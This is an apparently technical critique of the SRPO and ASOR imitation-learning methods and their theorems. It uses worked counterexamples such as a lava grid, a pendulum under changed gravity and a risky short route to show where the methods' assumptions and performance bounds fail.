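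Following the route is a stronger requirement than matching the state distribution, but Theorem 4.2 equates them. Its proof compares the rewards of two actions that lead from the same s to the same s'. But policies with equal state distributions can take different steps, as the clockwise expert and the anticlockwise imitator do. Suppose a car starts at a random point on a ring road and earns 1 for each clockwise step and −1 for each anticlockwise step. If the source and target are the same environment, ε, L and δ are all zero, and the theorem bounds an anticlockwise driver's loss at zero. At γ = 0.99, however, that driver's return is −100, while the best return is 100.

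One fix for the theorem is to assume that the reward depends only on the current state, apart from the action cost. Another is to have the learner match pairs of consecutive states, as GAIfO does in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018). The usual objection to matching pairs, that the learner may be unable to make some of the expert's steps, does not apply in deterministic homomorphous environments. Theorem 4.3 does not have this problem because its proof compares identical steps throughout.

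### Continuous actions have no action gap

The condition in Theorem 4.3 works for an agent that chooses between a few separate actions, such as "left" and "right". But a motor can apply any torque within its range, including torques arbitrarily close to the best one. If the reward, the next state and the value all change continuously with the action, the loss from a wrong action shrinks to zero as that action approaches the best one. The action gap is then zero, so no choice of L, K or ε can satisfy the condition, even when the two environments are identical.

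A wrong action in the pendulum task may barely reduce the reward. Gymnasium's *Pendulum*, a standard software version of the task, gives a reward of −(θ² + 0.1·speed² + 0.001·torque²) at each step, where θ is the angle from upright. The best torque for a motionless, upright rod is zero. A torque of 0.01 immediately lowers the reward by 0.0000001 and gives the rod a speed of 0.0015 radians per second, which the motor can correct with a further loss of a few millionths at most.

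Xue and colleagues call the assumption about the gap mild. They argue that the gap is large in autonomous driving because deviating from the best policy can be very dangerous. That is true of a swerve, but the gap is the minimum over all wrong actions, including nearly harmless ones such as a steering angle a hundredth of a degree off. Their other example is video recommendation, where L is small because the choice of video hardly matters as long as the user is satisfied. A finite catalogue of videos can have a positive gap, but two nearly interchangeable videos make it tiny. The minimum also covers states that a good policy never visits.

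The theorem's conclusion may still be true when its condition fails. If the reward doesn't penalize actions, the map argument also covers continuous actions, since it needs only a single best next state. If it does, a change in dynamics will typically move the best route at least slightly. The bound of 2LKε/(1−γ) still applies, because its derivation doesn't involve the action gap. For robots, the defensible claim is therefore that the expert's route remains *nearly as good* as the best one. This is weaker than saying that the optimal state distributions are equal, since two routes with almost the same return can pass through quite different states.

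### Gravity changes what a pendulum can reach

Changing gravity breaks equal reachability even for the pendulum in the SRPO paper. The torques in the paper's plots run from −2 to 2, which is also the range that Gymnasium allows. The documentation of prt-rl, a software library for reinforcement learning, gives the equation of motion. For a rod with mass and length 1, the angular acceleration is 1.5·g·sin θ + 3·torque. With steps of 0.05 seconds, the speed therefore changes in one step by

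0.075·g·sin θ + 0.15·torque

The motor can contribute anything between −0.3 and 0.3, and gravity sets the rest. For a horizontal rod at rest, this gives different speeds after one step:

| Gravity | Lowest speed after one step | Highest speed after one step | Largest lean at which the motor can hold the rod still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.075 | 0.675 | 53° |
| 10 | 0.450 | 1.050 | 24° |

The rod can reach a speed of 0.2 in one step at gravity 5 but not at gravity 10. The two ranges of reachable speeds coincide only when sin θ is zero, when the rod is upright or hanging straight down. At every other angle, some next states are reachable under only one of the two gravities, so the environments are not strictly homomorphous.

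Even so, the density plots for the two gravities look much alike, because the motor is strong enough under either gravity to make the small corrections needed to balance near the upright position. This suggests that equal reachability is a stricter condition than necessary. The map argument also works if the target environment allows the source's best route and contains no better one, however many other steps the dynamics shift adds or removes.

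### When chance decides the next state

The proofs assume that taking an action in a given state always leads to the same next state. This is reasonable for most simulated robots, but other drivers on the road and users of a video app are less predictable. The definition of homomorphous environments covers random transitions because it is written in terms of probabilities, but it depends only on which next states are possible, not on how likely they are.

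One action is enough to show the difference. An agent starts in a lobby, where its only action leads to room X or room Y, and it stays in that room for good. In the source, the probabilities are 0.9 for X and 0.1 for Y. In the target they are 0.1 and 0.9. Both rooms are possible in both environments, so the environments are homomorphous. With γ = 0.9, the state distributions are as follows:

| State | Source | Target |
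|---|---|---|
| Lobby | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Room X | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Room Y | 0.09 | 0.81 |

The agent has only one policy, so that policy is optimal in both environments, but it produces very different state distributions in them. If each step in room X earns a reward of 1, the return is 8.1 in the source and 0.9 in the target. The action gap doesn't prevent this because there is no wrong action to take. The proof of Theorem 4.2 also fails at its second step, where Xue and colleagues infer from equal reachability that some policy in the target reproduces the source's optimal state distribution, because no such policy exists here.

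The map argument would hold again under a stricter condition. An agent in state s can mix its actions to produce any of a set of probability distributions over next states. If that set is the same in both environments for every s, and the reward depends only on s and s', the equation for V is again identical in both. The lobby fails this condition because its set contains only one distribution in each environment, 0.9/0.1 in the source and 0.1/0.9 in the target. The icy junction also fails it if no action gives the car a better than even chance of moving, although crossing remains possible.

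### Different mazes and expensive actions

Xue and colleagues say their theory does not guarantee SRPO's performance in two kinds of environment. One is a set of mazes with different obstacle layouts, which are not homomorphous. If a parked trolley blocks the short corridor, the delivery robot can no longer enter it from the hall, and its best route is the long corridor. The expert's record contains no states from the long corridor, so an extra reward for matching the record would favour the blocked one.

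The other is a stock market with very high transaction fees, where L can be large. The trader's action is the size of the order, and the fee depends on it. Suppose a broker starts filling only half of each order but still charges for all of it. The trader can reach the same holdings by placing orders twice as large. The extra cost hardly matters when fees are low, but when fees are high, those holdings may no longer be worth it.

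In 2023, Xue and colleagues left open whether similar results hold without assuming equal reachability. In their 2025 paper on globally accessible states, they call this assumption an oversimplification for many tasks and replace it with a weaker one that allows the learner extra steps.

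## Moved hazards and states that become inaccessible

The trolley in the short corridor illustrates an objection that Xue and colleagues raised to the premise behind SRPO. They argue that when the dynamics change, some of the states that experts visited may become impossible to reach. How often the source expert visited those states is then a misleading guide to the target. They propose imitating only the expert states that an agent can reach in every environment considered. The definitions and theorems below follow their March 2025 preprint. They published a peer-reviewed version at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July.

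The learner can't collect the extra reward at an unreachable state, so the harm comes from the states it has to use instead. The expert never entered the long corridor, so ζ(s) is zero there, and the extra reward β log(ζ(s)/d(s)) becomes an infinite penalty on the only open route to the dock. A trained classifier gives a finite penalty, which still pushes the robot away from the dock.

For methods that match pairs of consecutive states, Burnwal and colleagues recommend identifying the steps the learner can make and matching only those. The 2025 proposal applies this idea to single states.

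### The lava grid

The main example in the 2025 paper is a small maze with lava, built in Minigrid, a software library of grid-world tasks. A state consists of three numbers: the agent's row, its column, and a flag that is 1 if there is lava one step away and 0 otherwise. The agent can move in four directions. Each step gives a reward of -0.02, and reaching the goal adds 1. Stepping into lava ends the episode before the agent can reach the goal.

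There are two blocks of lava. One is always in row 1, and the other is in row 2, 3, 4 or 5, depending on the environment. The reward function stays the same, but the dynamics change, because the same move from the same square can lead to safe ground in one environment and to lava in another.

A related Minigrid task, Farama Foundation's *Dist Shift*, has the start in the top-left corner and the goal in the top-right, with lava between them. An invented layout in the same style makes the effect of the moving hazard easy to calculate. Let the grid have five rows and seven columns, and let each block of lava cover columns 3 to 5 of its row. The best routes are then as follows:

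| Row of the moving lava | Row in which the best route crosses | Steps | Return without discounting | Return at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 3, 4 or 5 | 2 | 8 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

An expert trained with the lava in row 4 spends its time in row 2. If the lava moves to row 2, that route becomes fatal, and the best crossing is one row further down, where the expert never went. The two layouts have different optimal state distributions even though the start, goal and reward are the same. Xue and colleagues call this a break of accessibility.

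A single policy that uses the flag takes the shortest route for every position of the lava. The agent goes to row 2, column 2, then continues to the right if the flag is 0 or moves down a row if it is 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning could find this policy without any expert, so the grid tests whether expert states speed up learning or hinder it.

### Globally accessible states

A *globally accessible state* is one that, in every environment considered, some policy visits with non-zero probability. The policy can be different in each environment, and it doesn't have to be a good one. Write S⁺ for the set of these states. Xue and colleagues restrict the optimal state distribution of a source environment to S⁺ and rescale it so that it adds up to 1 again:

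ζ⁺(s) = d(s) / Σ d(s'), summed over s' in S⁺, for s in S⁺, and ζ⁺(s) = 0 for every other state

The definition must specify whether stepping into lava counts as visiting that square. If it does, every square is accessible, because an agent can always step into lava, and the restriction removes nothing. Xue and colleagues treat lava squares as inaccessible, which is the natural reading if entering lava sends the agent straight to a separate "game over" state.

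Even with that convention, the restriction can remove too much or too little. In the invented layout, each square in columns 3 to 5 is lava in at least one environment, so none of them is globally accessible, yet every route to the goal crosses those columns. Suppose instead that the moving lava is only ever in row 2 or row 4, the two cases the paper illustrates. Row 3 is then accessible in both environments, so the restriction keeps it in a reference taken from the first, although the agent should cross in row 2 in the second. Xue and colleagues expect the restriction to filter out such states, which are optimal in one environment and suboptimal in another.

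The delivery robot shows what the restriction does to the numbers. Suppose that the trolley closes the long corridor in one environment and the short corridor in the other, so that only the hall and the dock are globally accessible. At γ = 0.9 the best policies have these distributions:

| State | Long corridor closed | Restricted to S⁺ | Short corridor closed | Restricted to S⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
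| Hall | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Short corridor | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long corridor | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Dock | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.88 |

The idea is attractive because the two restricted distributions are nearly identical. They leave out the choice of corridor, which differs between the environments, and keep the shared behavior of leaving the hall and spending as long as possible at the dock.

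But no policy can produce either restricted distribution. The robot cannot get from the hall to the dock without spending time in a corridor, so its share at the dock never rises above 0.81 in the first environment or 0.73 in the second. This matters because the formal problem in the 2025 paper compares the restricted reference with the learner's *full* state distribution:

maximise the average return over all environments, subject to distance(d, ζ⁺) < δ in every environment

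Here d is the learner's state distribution in a given environment. One distance Xue and colleagues use is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is the average of the KL divergences from d and from ζ⁺ to their midpoint. Unlike the KL divergence of d from ζ⁺, it stays finite when the learner visits states outside the reference. With the reference from the first environment, the best policy's divergence is about 0.03 in that environment and 0.06 in the second. A limit of 0.02 would therefore rule out the best policy even in the environment that supplied the reference.

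Restricting both the learner's and the expert's distributions to accessible states would solve this. The learner's time in the corridors would no longer count in the comparison, and the divergence between the best policies in the two environments would be only about 0.0001. The introduction to the 2025 paper describes the constraint this way, but the equation restricts only the expert's distribution.

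### How ASOR works

The practical method is *Accessible State Oriented Regularization*, or ASOR. Like SRPO, it is an addition to an existing learning algorithm and works by changing the reward. The published listing builds it on ESCP, an online algorithm with a context encoder. A round of training differs from SRPO's in how the algorithm chooses the reference states and in what it adds to the reward:

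1. After the policy has gathered experience in one of the training environments, the algorithm draws a batch from the stored data.
2. It ranks the states in two ways, by their estimated value and by an estimate of how often agents have visited them.
3. States in the top share ρ₁ by value and the top share ρ₂ by visits become the reference set. The listing gives this set a share of ρ₁ρ₂, so with both at 0.5, a setting that Xue and colleagues tried, it holds a quarter of the batch. All other states form the second set.
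4. A classifier ω trains on the two sets as in SRPO, but the algorithm adds β log ω(s) to each reward instead of a term based on the ratio. The base algorithm then learns from the altered rewards.

Ranking states by visits is the main change from SRPO. Xue and colleagues justify it by splitting the ratio of the restricted reference distribution to the learner's distribution into two factors. The first is the ratio that SRPO estimates, and they again treat high value as a sign that it is large. The second compares how often a policy visits the state as a globally accessible state with how often the learner visits it at all. They treat frequent visits across the environments as a sign that this factor is large.

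In a continuous state space, the same state almost never occurs twice, so ASOR can't count visits and instead estimates how often states are visited in one of two ways. For simulated robots and other tasks with small observations, it trains several networks to predict the next state. Their predictions tend to differ less where there is more training data, so similar predictions indicate a frequently visited state. For larger tasks, where such predictions are unreliable, it uses *random network distillation*. A network with fixed random weights assigns an arbitrary output to every state, and a second network learns to predict that output from the states in the data. The second network's error is larger on states unlike those in the data.

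Both substitutes measure where agents have been rather than where they could go. In the lava grid, Xue and colleagues observed more disagreement further from the start, where the goal probably is, even though the goal is accessible in every environment. The algorithm could also make the opposite mistake and count an inaccessible state as accessible. In the invented layout, the best route crosses in row 2 for three of the four lava positions. A well-trained agent will visit those squares often, so the algorithm will probably count them as accessible, although they are lava in the fourth environment.

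That mistake may help, because applying the definition strictly would drop every square in the middle of the grid, while the visit count keeps the crossing that is right three times out of four. In practice, ASOR favours states that are valuable and common in the pooled data, which is reasonable but differs from imitating experts only on globally accessible states.

### A penalty on every step

The added reward β log ω(s) is also never positive, because ω is a probability, so it penalizes the agent in every state, though less in reference states. This is harmless if episodes have a fixed length, because adding the same constant to every step doesn't change which policy is best. If episodes can end early, the penalty gives the agent a reason to end them quickly by any means.

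Suppose a classifier has learned nothing yet and its reference set is a quarter of each batch. If it trains on the two sets as they are, its output is about 0.25 everywhere. With β = 0.1, each step then reduces the reward by an additional 0.14. With the moving lava in row 2 of the invented layout, the agent gets 0.80 − 1.39 = −0.59 for taking the ten-step route to the goal. It gets −0.32 for walking two steps into the nearest lava, so it would do better to end the episode there than to reach the goal. A smaller β weakens this effect, and so does a good classifier, which raises ω along the best route.

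The form of the penalty also does not quite follow from the constraint. If ω is high on reference states, the learner's states enter the distance through log(1−ω), so reducing the distance calls for an extra reward of −β log(1−ω). Both forms favour reference states, but the derived one is never negative. In the same example, it would give the agent about 0.03 per step, more than the 0.02 deducted at each step, and so encourage it to wander. Designers who use either form in a task that can end early need to check whether its constant part encourages the agent to prolong the episode or to end it.

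### Allowing for detours

To prove a performance guarantee, Xue and colleagues need a condition on how far the environments may differ. Homomorphous environments allow the same one-step moves from every state. The 2025 paper allows the learner several steps to get where the expert got in one. (It names HIDIL, from 2020, as the only earlier method to address the mismatch, and HIDIL also gives the learner extra steps to reach the expert's next state.)

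Take any step from s to s' that is possible in environment 1. Environment 2 is *M-R_s accessible* from environment 1 if, for every such step, an agent in environment 2 can get from s to s' in N steps, where N is at most M, and

|r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(N−2) r_(N−1) + (1−γ^(N−1)) V(s)| ≤ R_s

The terms r₁ to r_(N−1) are the rewards for the N−1 additional steps, and V(s) is the value of the best policy in environment 1. The last part accounts for the delay, since all rewards after the detour arrive N−1 steps later. M limits the length of the detour, and R_s is meant to limit how much reward is lost by taking it.

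When M = 1, there is no detour, so the sum has no terms, the factor 1−γ⁰ is zero, and R_s can be zero. The condition then requires every one-step move in environment 1 to be a one-step move in environment 2. If the reverse also holds, the environments are homomorphous, which is why Xue and colleagues call their earlier assumption the 1-0 special case.

The lava grid is reported to be 3-0.03 accessible. A three-step detour adds two steps, for a penalty of 0.02 + 0.99 × 0.02, or about 0.040, at γ = 0.99. With a value of 0.78, the delay term is (1−0.99²) × 0.78, or about 0.015. The two terms have opposite signs in the formula, so they sum to about 0.024 in absolute value, close to the published 0.03.

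However, the step costs and the delay both reduce the agent's return, so they should add up rather than partly cancel. The loss from a detour is (1−γ^(N−1))V(s) *minus* the rewards on the additional steps. Here it is about 0.055, which matches the difference between the unrounded best returns in the table of routes. The published formula has a plus sign because of an error in the proof that compares the values of two environments. With V(s) = 1 and a step cost of 0.01, that formula gives a loss of exactly zero for a detour of any length, but taking three steps instead of one actually loses about 0.04.

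### What the guarantee permits

Theorem 3.5 assumes that all the environments are M-R_s accessible from one another and that the learner's state distribution stays within a Jensen–Shannon divergence of δ from the restricted reference in each of them. It then gives

policy's average return ≥ best return in the most favourable environment − (2R_s + 6L + 2R_max·δ)/(1−γ)

The proof adds up four losses:

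- The best returns in two environments differ by at most (R_s + 2L)/(1−γ).
- Confining the best policy to accessible states loses at most another (R_s + 2L)/(1−γ).
- A policy that reproduces the restricted reference exactly may need different actions, which costs at most 2L/(1−γ).
- The learner matches that policy only approximately, which accounts for 2R_max·δ/(1−γ).

In the lava grid the reward doesn't depend on the action, so L is zero. If the match is also perfect, the permitted loss with the published R_s of 0.03 is 0.06/(1−γ), or 6 at γ = 0.99, even though the best return is below 1. The worst possible policy wanders forever and collects −0.02/(1−γ) = −2, while the theorem guarantees a return of about 0.78 − 6 = −5.2 in the invented layout. Every policy therefore satisfies the guarantee, including one that heads straight for the lava. With the corrected R_s of 0.055, the permitted loss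 rises to about 11.

The bound is loose because it divides by 1−γ, which amounts to assuming that the agent needs a new detour at every step forever. In the grid, the agent makes one detour and loses 0.055. A useful bound would have to depend on the number of detours in the best route.

The third loss in the proof raises a deeper problem, because Xue and colleagues assume that some policy has a state distribution equal to the restricted reference. The delivery robot example shows that such a policy may not exist. An agent that must pass through excluded states spends some of its time in them, but the restricted reference gives them zero probability. The paper's second theorem assumes only that the two distributions agree on the accessible states, but this is no easier to satisfy. The reference's probabilities on those states add up to 1, so a policy that matches them can't spend time in any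 other state.

M-R_s accessibility rules such cases out, but only by ruling out inaccessible states altogether. If every step in environment 1 has a substitute in environment 2, an agent in environment 2 can chain the substitutes together to reach every state on any route from environment 1. When the condition holds in both directions, any state that is reachable in one environment is reachable in all of them, so the restriction to S⁺ removes no state that an expert could have visited. The trolley fails the condition for every M because no detour leads into a closed corridor. The lava grid also fails it for every M, because the agent can step from column 3 to column 4 of row 2 when the lava is in row 4, but when the lava is in row 2, the episode ends before the agent can take that step.

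The theorem therefore concerns environments that differ in route length, and hardly addresses the problem that motivated the method, which is that some states become inaccessible. Even for detours, a policy that matches the expert's state distribution may not exist, because a detour requires spending more time in some states than the expert did.

The last term of the bound is also too small. Suppose an agent chooses once between a room with a reward of 1 per step and a room with a reward of −1 per step, and picks the wrong one in 1% of runs. At γ = 0.99, this lowers its average return by 1.98. R_s and L are zero because there is only one environment, and δ is about 0.0034, so the bound allows a loss of only 0.69. By Pinsker's inequality, a correct version of the term is 2√2·R_max·√δ/(1−γ). This version holds in the example, but it allows a loss of about 17, so it is not very informative.

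### Finite data and large detour costs

A second result, Theorem 3.7, covers a reference that the learner knows only from m sampled states. It replaces the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the *network distance*, the largest difference in average output that any neural network in a given class can produce between the two distributions. With high probability, the permitted loss is then

(2R_s + 8L)/(1−γ) plus a term proportional to (1/√m + δ)/(1−γ)

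where δ now bounds the network distance. Four times as many sampled states halve the 1/√m part, but they leave the detour cost unchanged. In the lava grid a loss of 6 would remain permissible with unlimited data.

In a summary for general readers, Xue and colleagues state that ASOR guarantees a smaller performance loss than previous alternatives. They support this by comparing its bounds with earlier ones that grow with 1/(1−γ)², but SRPO's bound already grew with 1/(1−γ). In homomorphous environments, where both theorems apply, the action term is 6L in the 2025 ASOR theorem and 2L in SRPO's. For Ant at γ = 0.99, this term permits a loss of 300 out of a maximum return of 600, compared with 100 under SRPO. SRPO's bound also has a term for the difference in dynamics, but it adds only about 3.5 at ε = 0.1. The 2025 theorem therefore covers a wider range of environments, but its guarantee is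 looser in the ones that SRPO already covered.

Xue and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds become weak when R_s is large, which happens if a state with a very low reward lies on the optimal route in some environments but not in others. Their example assigns a reward of −100 to the square at row 3, column 4 of the lava grid. R_s can then be as large as 100. At γ = 0.99 the permitted loss would be 20,000, while the best return with the lower lava in row 2 is about 1. They add that these theoretical problems will not affect how well ASOR performs in practice, but only experiments can test that claim.

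## States that stay accessible but stop being optimal

Xue and colleagues (2025) name the break of accessibility as the main reason the best routes through the lava grid differ. Losing access to states is enough to make imitation fail, but a dynamics shift can also change the transition probabilities while leaving every state accessible, so that the old route is still open but has become a bad choice. Limiting imitation to globally accessible states doesn't help in this case, because there is no inaccessible state to remove.

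### A short route that becomes risky

Suppose an agent can reach a goal by two routes that part at the start, and it cannot turn back. The short route takes four moves. On each of the second and third moves, the agent slips into a hazard with probability p, and slipping gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode. The safe route takes eight moves and has no hazards. Each move gives a reward of −0.02, reaching the goal gives 1, and there is no discounting.

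The safe route always returns 1 − 8 × 0.02 = 0.84. On the short route, the agent avoids both slips with probability (1−p)². It always makes the first two moves, makes the third with probability 1−p, and makes the fourth with probability (1−p)². Its expected return is therefore

(1−p)² − [1 − (1−p)²] − 0.02 × [2 + (1−p) + (1−p)²]

At p = 0.01 this comes to 0.881, so an expert takes the short route. At p = 0.10 it comes to 0.546, so an expert takes the safe one. The two routes are equally good at a p of about 0.02, so raising the risk of slipping from 0.01 by roughly one percentage point is enough to reverse the choice.

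The same transitions are possible at both values of p, so the two environments are homomorphous. In both, a policy that takes the short route visits all three of the route's intermediate states with positive probability, so these states are globally accessible. A reference distribution from the environment with p = 0.01 therefore still favours the short route after it is restricted to accessible states. The earlier lobby example also changed the probabilities and kept the same possible transitions, but its agent had only one action, so the best decision could not change as it does here.

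*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) illustrates both causes with two grid worlds. The paper studies shields, which are programs that replace an agent's unsafe actions with safe ones. In the first grid, new obstacles cut off part of the path that the agent learned in training. In the second, a gate that was open during training stays shut until the third time step. Waiting for it to open is still the fastest way to the goal, but Jin and colleagues point out that if the gate stays shut until step 7 or later, the agent should walk around the obstacle instead. A simple shield that replaces each dangerous move with standing still keeps the agent at the gate whether the wait is short or long. The agent can eventually reach the squares beyond the gate in both cases, but whether it should go through depends only on how long it must wait.

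### How large a bonus changes the route

Suppose a designer uses the expert's record from the environment with p = 0.01 to give the agent a fixed bonus b for each visit to one of the short route's three intermediate states. (SRPO's added reward instead changes during training.) At p = 0.10, the agent makes 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 such visits on average, so the bonus adds 2.71b to the short route's return. Without the bonus, the short route is worse by 0.294, so the agent prefers it once b exceeds 0.294/2.71, or about 0.109.

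The threshold depends on how risky the short route has become:

| Slip probability p | Return of the short route | Loss from taking it instead of the safe route | Bonus above which the agent takes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.881 | none | any, including zero |
| 0.03 | 0.804 | 0.036 | 0.013 |
| 0.05 | 0.728 | 0.112 | 0.039 |
| 0.10 | 0.546 | 0.294 | 0.109 |
| 0.20 | 0.211 | 0.629 | 0.258 |

Below the threshold, the bonus may lead the agent to try the short route earlier in training, but a well-trained agent still ends up on the safe one. Above the threshold, the bonus changes the problem so that the short route is optimal, and more training won't fix the mistake.

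The size of the bonus also limits how much reward the agent loses. An agent that maximises reward plus bonus gives up reward only if it gains at least as much in bonus. On the short route it can collect at most 3b in bonus, so with a bonus of 0.02 it loses at most 0.06 in reward, however dangerous the route becomes. For any added reward, the loss is at most the extra reward the agent collects minus the extra reward the best policy would have collected.

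If the agent can turn back, a much smaller bonus causes problems. Each round trip from the start to the first intermediate state subtracts 0.04 from the agent's reward and adds b. If b is above 0.04, the agent's best policy is to walk back and forth forever, even at p = 0.01, where the expert's advice is right. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traces well-known "bugs" in reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards to guide learning, to bonuses that lack a particular form.

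In that form, the designer assigns a number called a potential to every state, and the agent's bonus for a step is the change in potential. For example, let the short route's intermediate states have a potential of 0.3 and all other states a potential of 0. Without discounting, the agent gains 0.3 when it enters the short route and loses 0.3 when it leaves, whether it reaches the goal or slips. The total is zero on both routes, so the bonus cannot change which one is best. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they also prove that any other added reward may make a suboptimal policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. (Rescaling all rewards by a positive factor is harmless too.)

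SRPO and ASOR add a reward for the state itself instead of a change in potential, so this protection does not cover them. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) raises the same concern about exploration bonuses, warning that a secondary reward can change the set of optimal policies.

### From harmless advice to a wrong policy

A fixed bonus produces an abrupt switch, while a penalty on the distance from a reference changes the policy gradually. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the penalty compares only how often the learner and the expert take each route. The expert's recordings come from the environment with p = 0.01, and 95 per cent of them follow the short route. If the learner takes the short route with probability x at p = 0.10, it maximises

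0.546x + 0.84(1−x) − β [ x log(x/0.95) + (1−x) log((1−x)/0.05) ]

Setting the derivative to zero gives the odds of taking the short route:

x/(1−x) = (0.95/0.05) × exp(−0.294/β)

The first factor is the expert's odds, and the second reduces them according to how much worse the short route has become. At p = 0.01, the exponent is +0.041/β instead, because the short route is better there. The results for several weights are as follows:

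| Regularisation weight β | Share of short routes at p = 0.01 | Share of short routes at p = 0.10 | Average return at p = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 99% | 0.1% | 0.84 |
| 0.05 | 98% | 5% | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 97% | 50% | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 96% | 88% | 0.58 |
| 1 | 95% | 93% | 0.57 |

At p = 0.01, the weight β hardly matters because the expert's advice is right. At p = 0.10, the learner mostly ignores the expert at β = 0.05 and mostly follows it at β = 0.3. Someone who tested the method only in environments like the source would see no reason to prefer one weight over another.

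The effect of the penalty weight β depends on its size relative to the differences in return. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a weight that worked in one task is a poor guide to the right weight in another. The effect also depends on the recordings. If none of them followed the safe route, the exact penalty would keep the learner on the short route at every positive β. With a classifier's finite estimate of the penalty, a small enough β can still let the learner take the safe route.

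### High speed in dense traffic

Xue and colleagues use driving as one of their main examples in arguing that imitation should be restricted to accessible states. Sparse traffic leaves room to drive fast, but in dense traffic, they argue, fast driving leads to collisions, so the best policy drives slowly. Speed is part of the state in the simulator they use, so the optimal state distributions differ. They conclude that states representing "safe driving at high speed" become inaccessible.

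Their formal definition does not necessarily support this conclusion, because it counts a state as accessible even if only a bad policy reaches it. A reckless driver in dense traffic can reach high speed shortly before hitting another car, so high speed is accessible in both environments. Dense traffic prevents the driver from continuing safely after reaching that speed. Driving fast here resembles taking the short route, with a collision in place of the slip.

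Whether an expert's state stays accessible but stops being optimal depends on what the state records. A car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs 75 metres to stop. Suppose the expert drove at that speed with 200 metres of clear road ahead, but the usual gap in the target environment is 40 metres. If the state includes the gap, the expert's states differ from those of a fast car in a 40-metre gap. If 200-metre gaps never open in dense traffic, the expert's states are inaccessible, and restricting imitation to accessible states removes them as intended. If such gaps occasionally open, the states are accessible but rare. If the state includes speed but not the gap, the same state covers both situations, and the expert's record makes it look good in both.

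If the designer adds the missing information to the state, such as the traffic density, each state can occur at only one density. Two environments with different densities would then have no accessible states in common, and there would be nothing left to imitate. The same thing happens if the state in the slip example includes p. A richer state description can therefore turn a change in a state's value into a loss of access, but it leaves less to transfer. The dispute over which cause is at work is thus partly about how to describe the state.

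### The swinging hammer

The same 2025 paper also uses an obstacle-race game in the style of *Fall Guys*. In one version of the course, the best route passes close to a swinging hammer. In another, the agent can stay well away from the hammer and avoid being knocked off the course. Xue and colleagues warn that imitating the states from the first version leads to poor performance in the second.

An agent in the second version can still walk up to the hammer, so the states near it will usually remain accessible. They are no longer the best choice because a safer route exists or because a hit has worse consequences. (The game also varies how far and in which direction a hit throws the agent.) Restricting the reference to accessible states again fails to exclude the states that cause the problem, and it may even exclude better ones. If the safer route exists only in the second version, its states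 are not *globally* accessible, so the reference leaves them out.

The game's rewards include the same values as the slip example: −0.02 for each time step, −1 for a fall and 1 for reaching the destination. Suppose that walking past the hammer saves four steps, that a fall ends the run, and that no other rewards matter. The shorter route avoids 0.08 in time penalties, but a fall lowers the total reward by about 2, because the agent gets −1 instead of 1. Walking past the hammer is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of a fall is below about 4 per cent. A slightly harder swing could raise the chance above that limit while leaving the whole course accessible.

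Jumping is an even clearer example. The best routes include jumps on courses with large height differences, but jumps only slow the agent down on flatter courses. The agent can jump on every course, so the definition does not exclude jumping states. Yet Xue and colleagues cite ASOR's low rate of unnecessary jumps as evidence that restricting imitation to accessible states works. If ASOR discourages needless jumps, some other part of the method is probably responsible.

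### What ranking by value and visits can catch

In ASOR's defense, the practical algorithm doesn't apply the definition. It ranks states by value and by visits, and either ranking can remove a state that is accessible but bad. For example, fast driving in dense traffic has a low value, and trained agents will rarely do it. This is a good defense, and the slip example shows to what extent it holds.

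Call the intermediate states of the short route X1 to X3 and those of the safe route Y1 to Y7. Suppose half the data comes from each environment, all ten states are equally common, and the state doesn't reveal p. The average value of each state is then as follows:

| State | Value at p = 0.01 | Value at p = 0.10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| X2 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
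| X3 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Y1 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Y4 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Y7 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

If the algorithm keeps the best half by value, the reference consists of X3 and Y4 to Y7. It drops X1 and X2, where the agent still faces at least one possible slip. X3 stays because a state's value depends only on what happens from that state onward. An agent in X3 is one safe move from the goal, and the risk it took to get there doesn't count. Four of the five reference states are on the safe route, which is a good choice at p = 0.10.

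The same reference favors the wrong route at p = 0.01, where the short route is better by 0.041. A bonus of b for each visit to a reference state adds 4b to the safe route and about 0.98b to the short one, so the safe route comes out ahead once b exceeds about 0.014. The filter has therefore moved the mistake from the other environment to this one. This is a sensible compromise because the loss is much smaller here.

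A context encoder that infers p would help the policy adapt to the environment, but it would not fully solve the problem. In both SRPO and ASOR, the classifier receives the state without the encoder's summary, so it assigns the same output to X1 at either value of p. The classifier's output can adapt only if the state itself shows what has changed.

Counting visits helps if the same states are optimal in most environments. When p is 0.10 in most of them, trained agents rarely take the short route, so its states are likely to drop out of the reference. When p is 0.01 in most of them, those states are common and valuable, so they stay in. Ranking by value and visits can therefore remove states that are bad in most environments, but it protects much less against states that are bad only in an unusual one.

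### Routes that take more effort

As with the delivery robot's swapped wires, a change in the effort required can reverse which route is better, even without a hazard. Suppose a fast route has a return of 1 − 0.1u², where u is the strength of the action it requires, and a slow route has a return of 0.8. At u = 1, the fast route is better, with a return of 0.9. If a heavier load or a weaker motor raises the required u to 2, its return drops to 0.6. The two routes have equal returns at u = √2, or about 1.41. The agent can still pass through the same states, but the extra effort now makes the fast route worse than the slow one. An added reward totaling more than 0.2 over the fast route would still lead the agent to choose it.

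The same mechanical change can make the fast route either suboptimal or inaccessible, depending on the motor's limits. If the motor can produce actions of up to 2, it can still follow the route with u = 2. If its limit is 1.5, it cannot, and the accessible-state restriction can remove the route.

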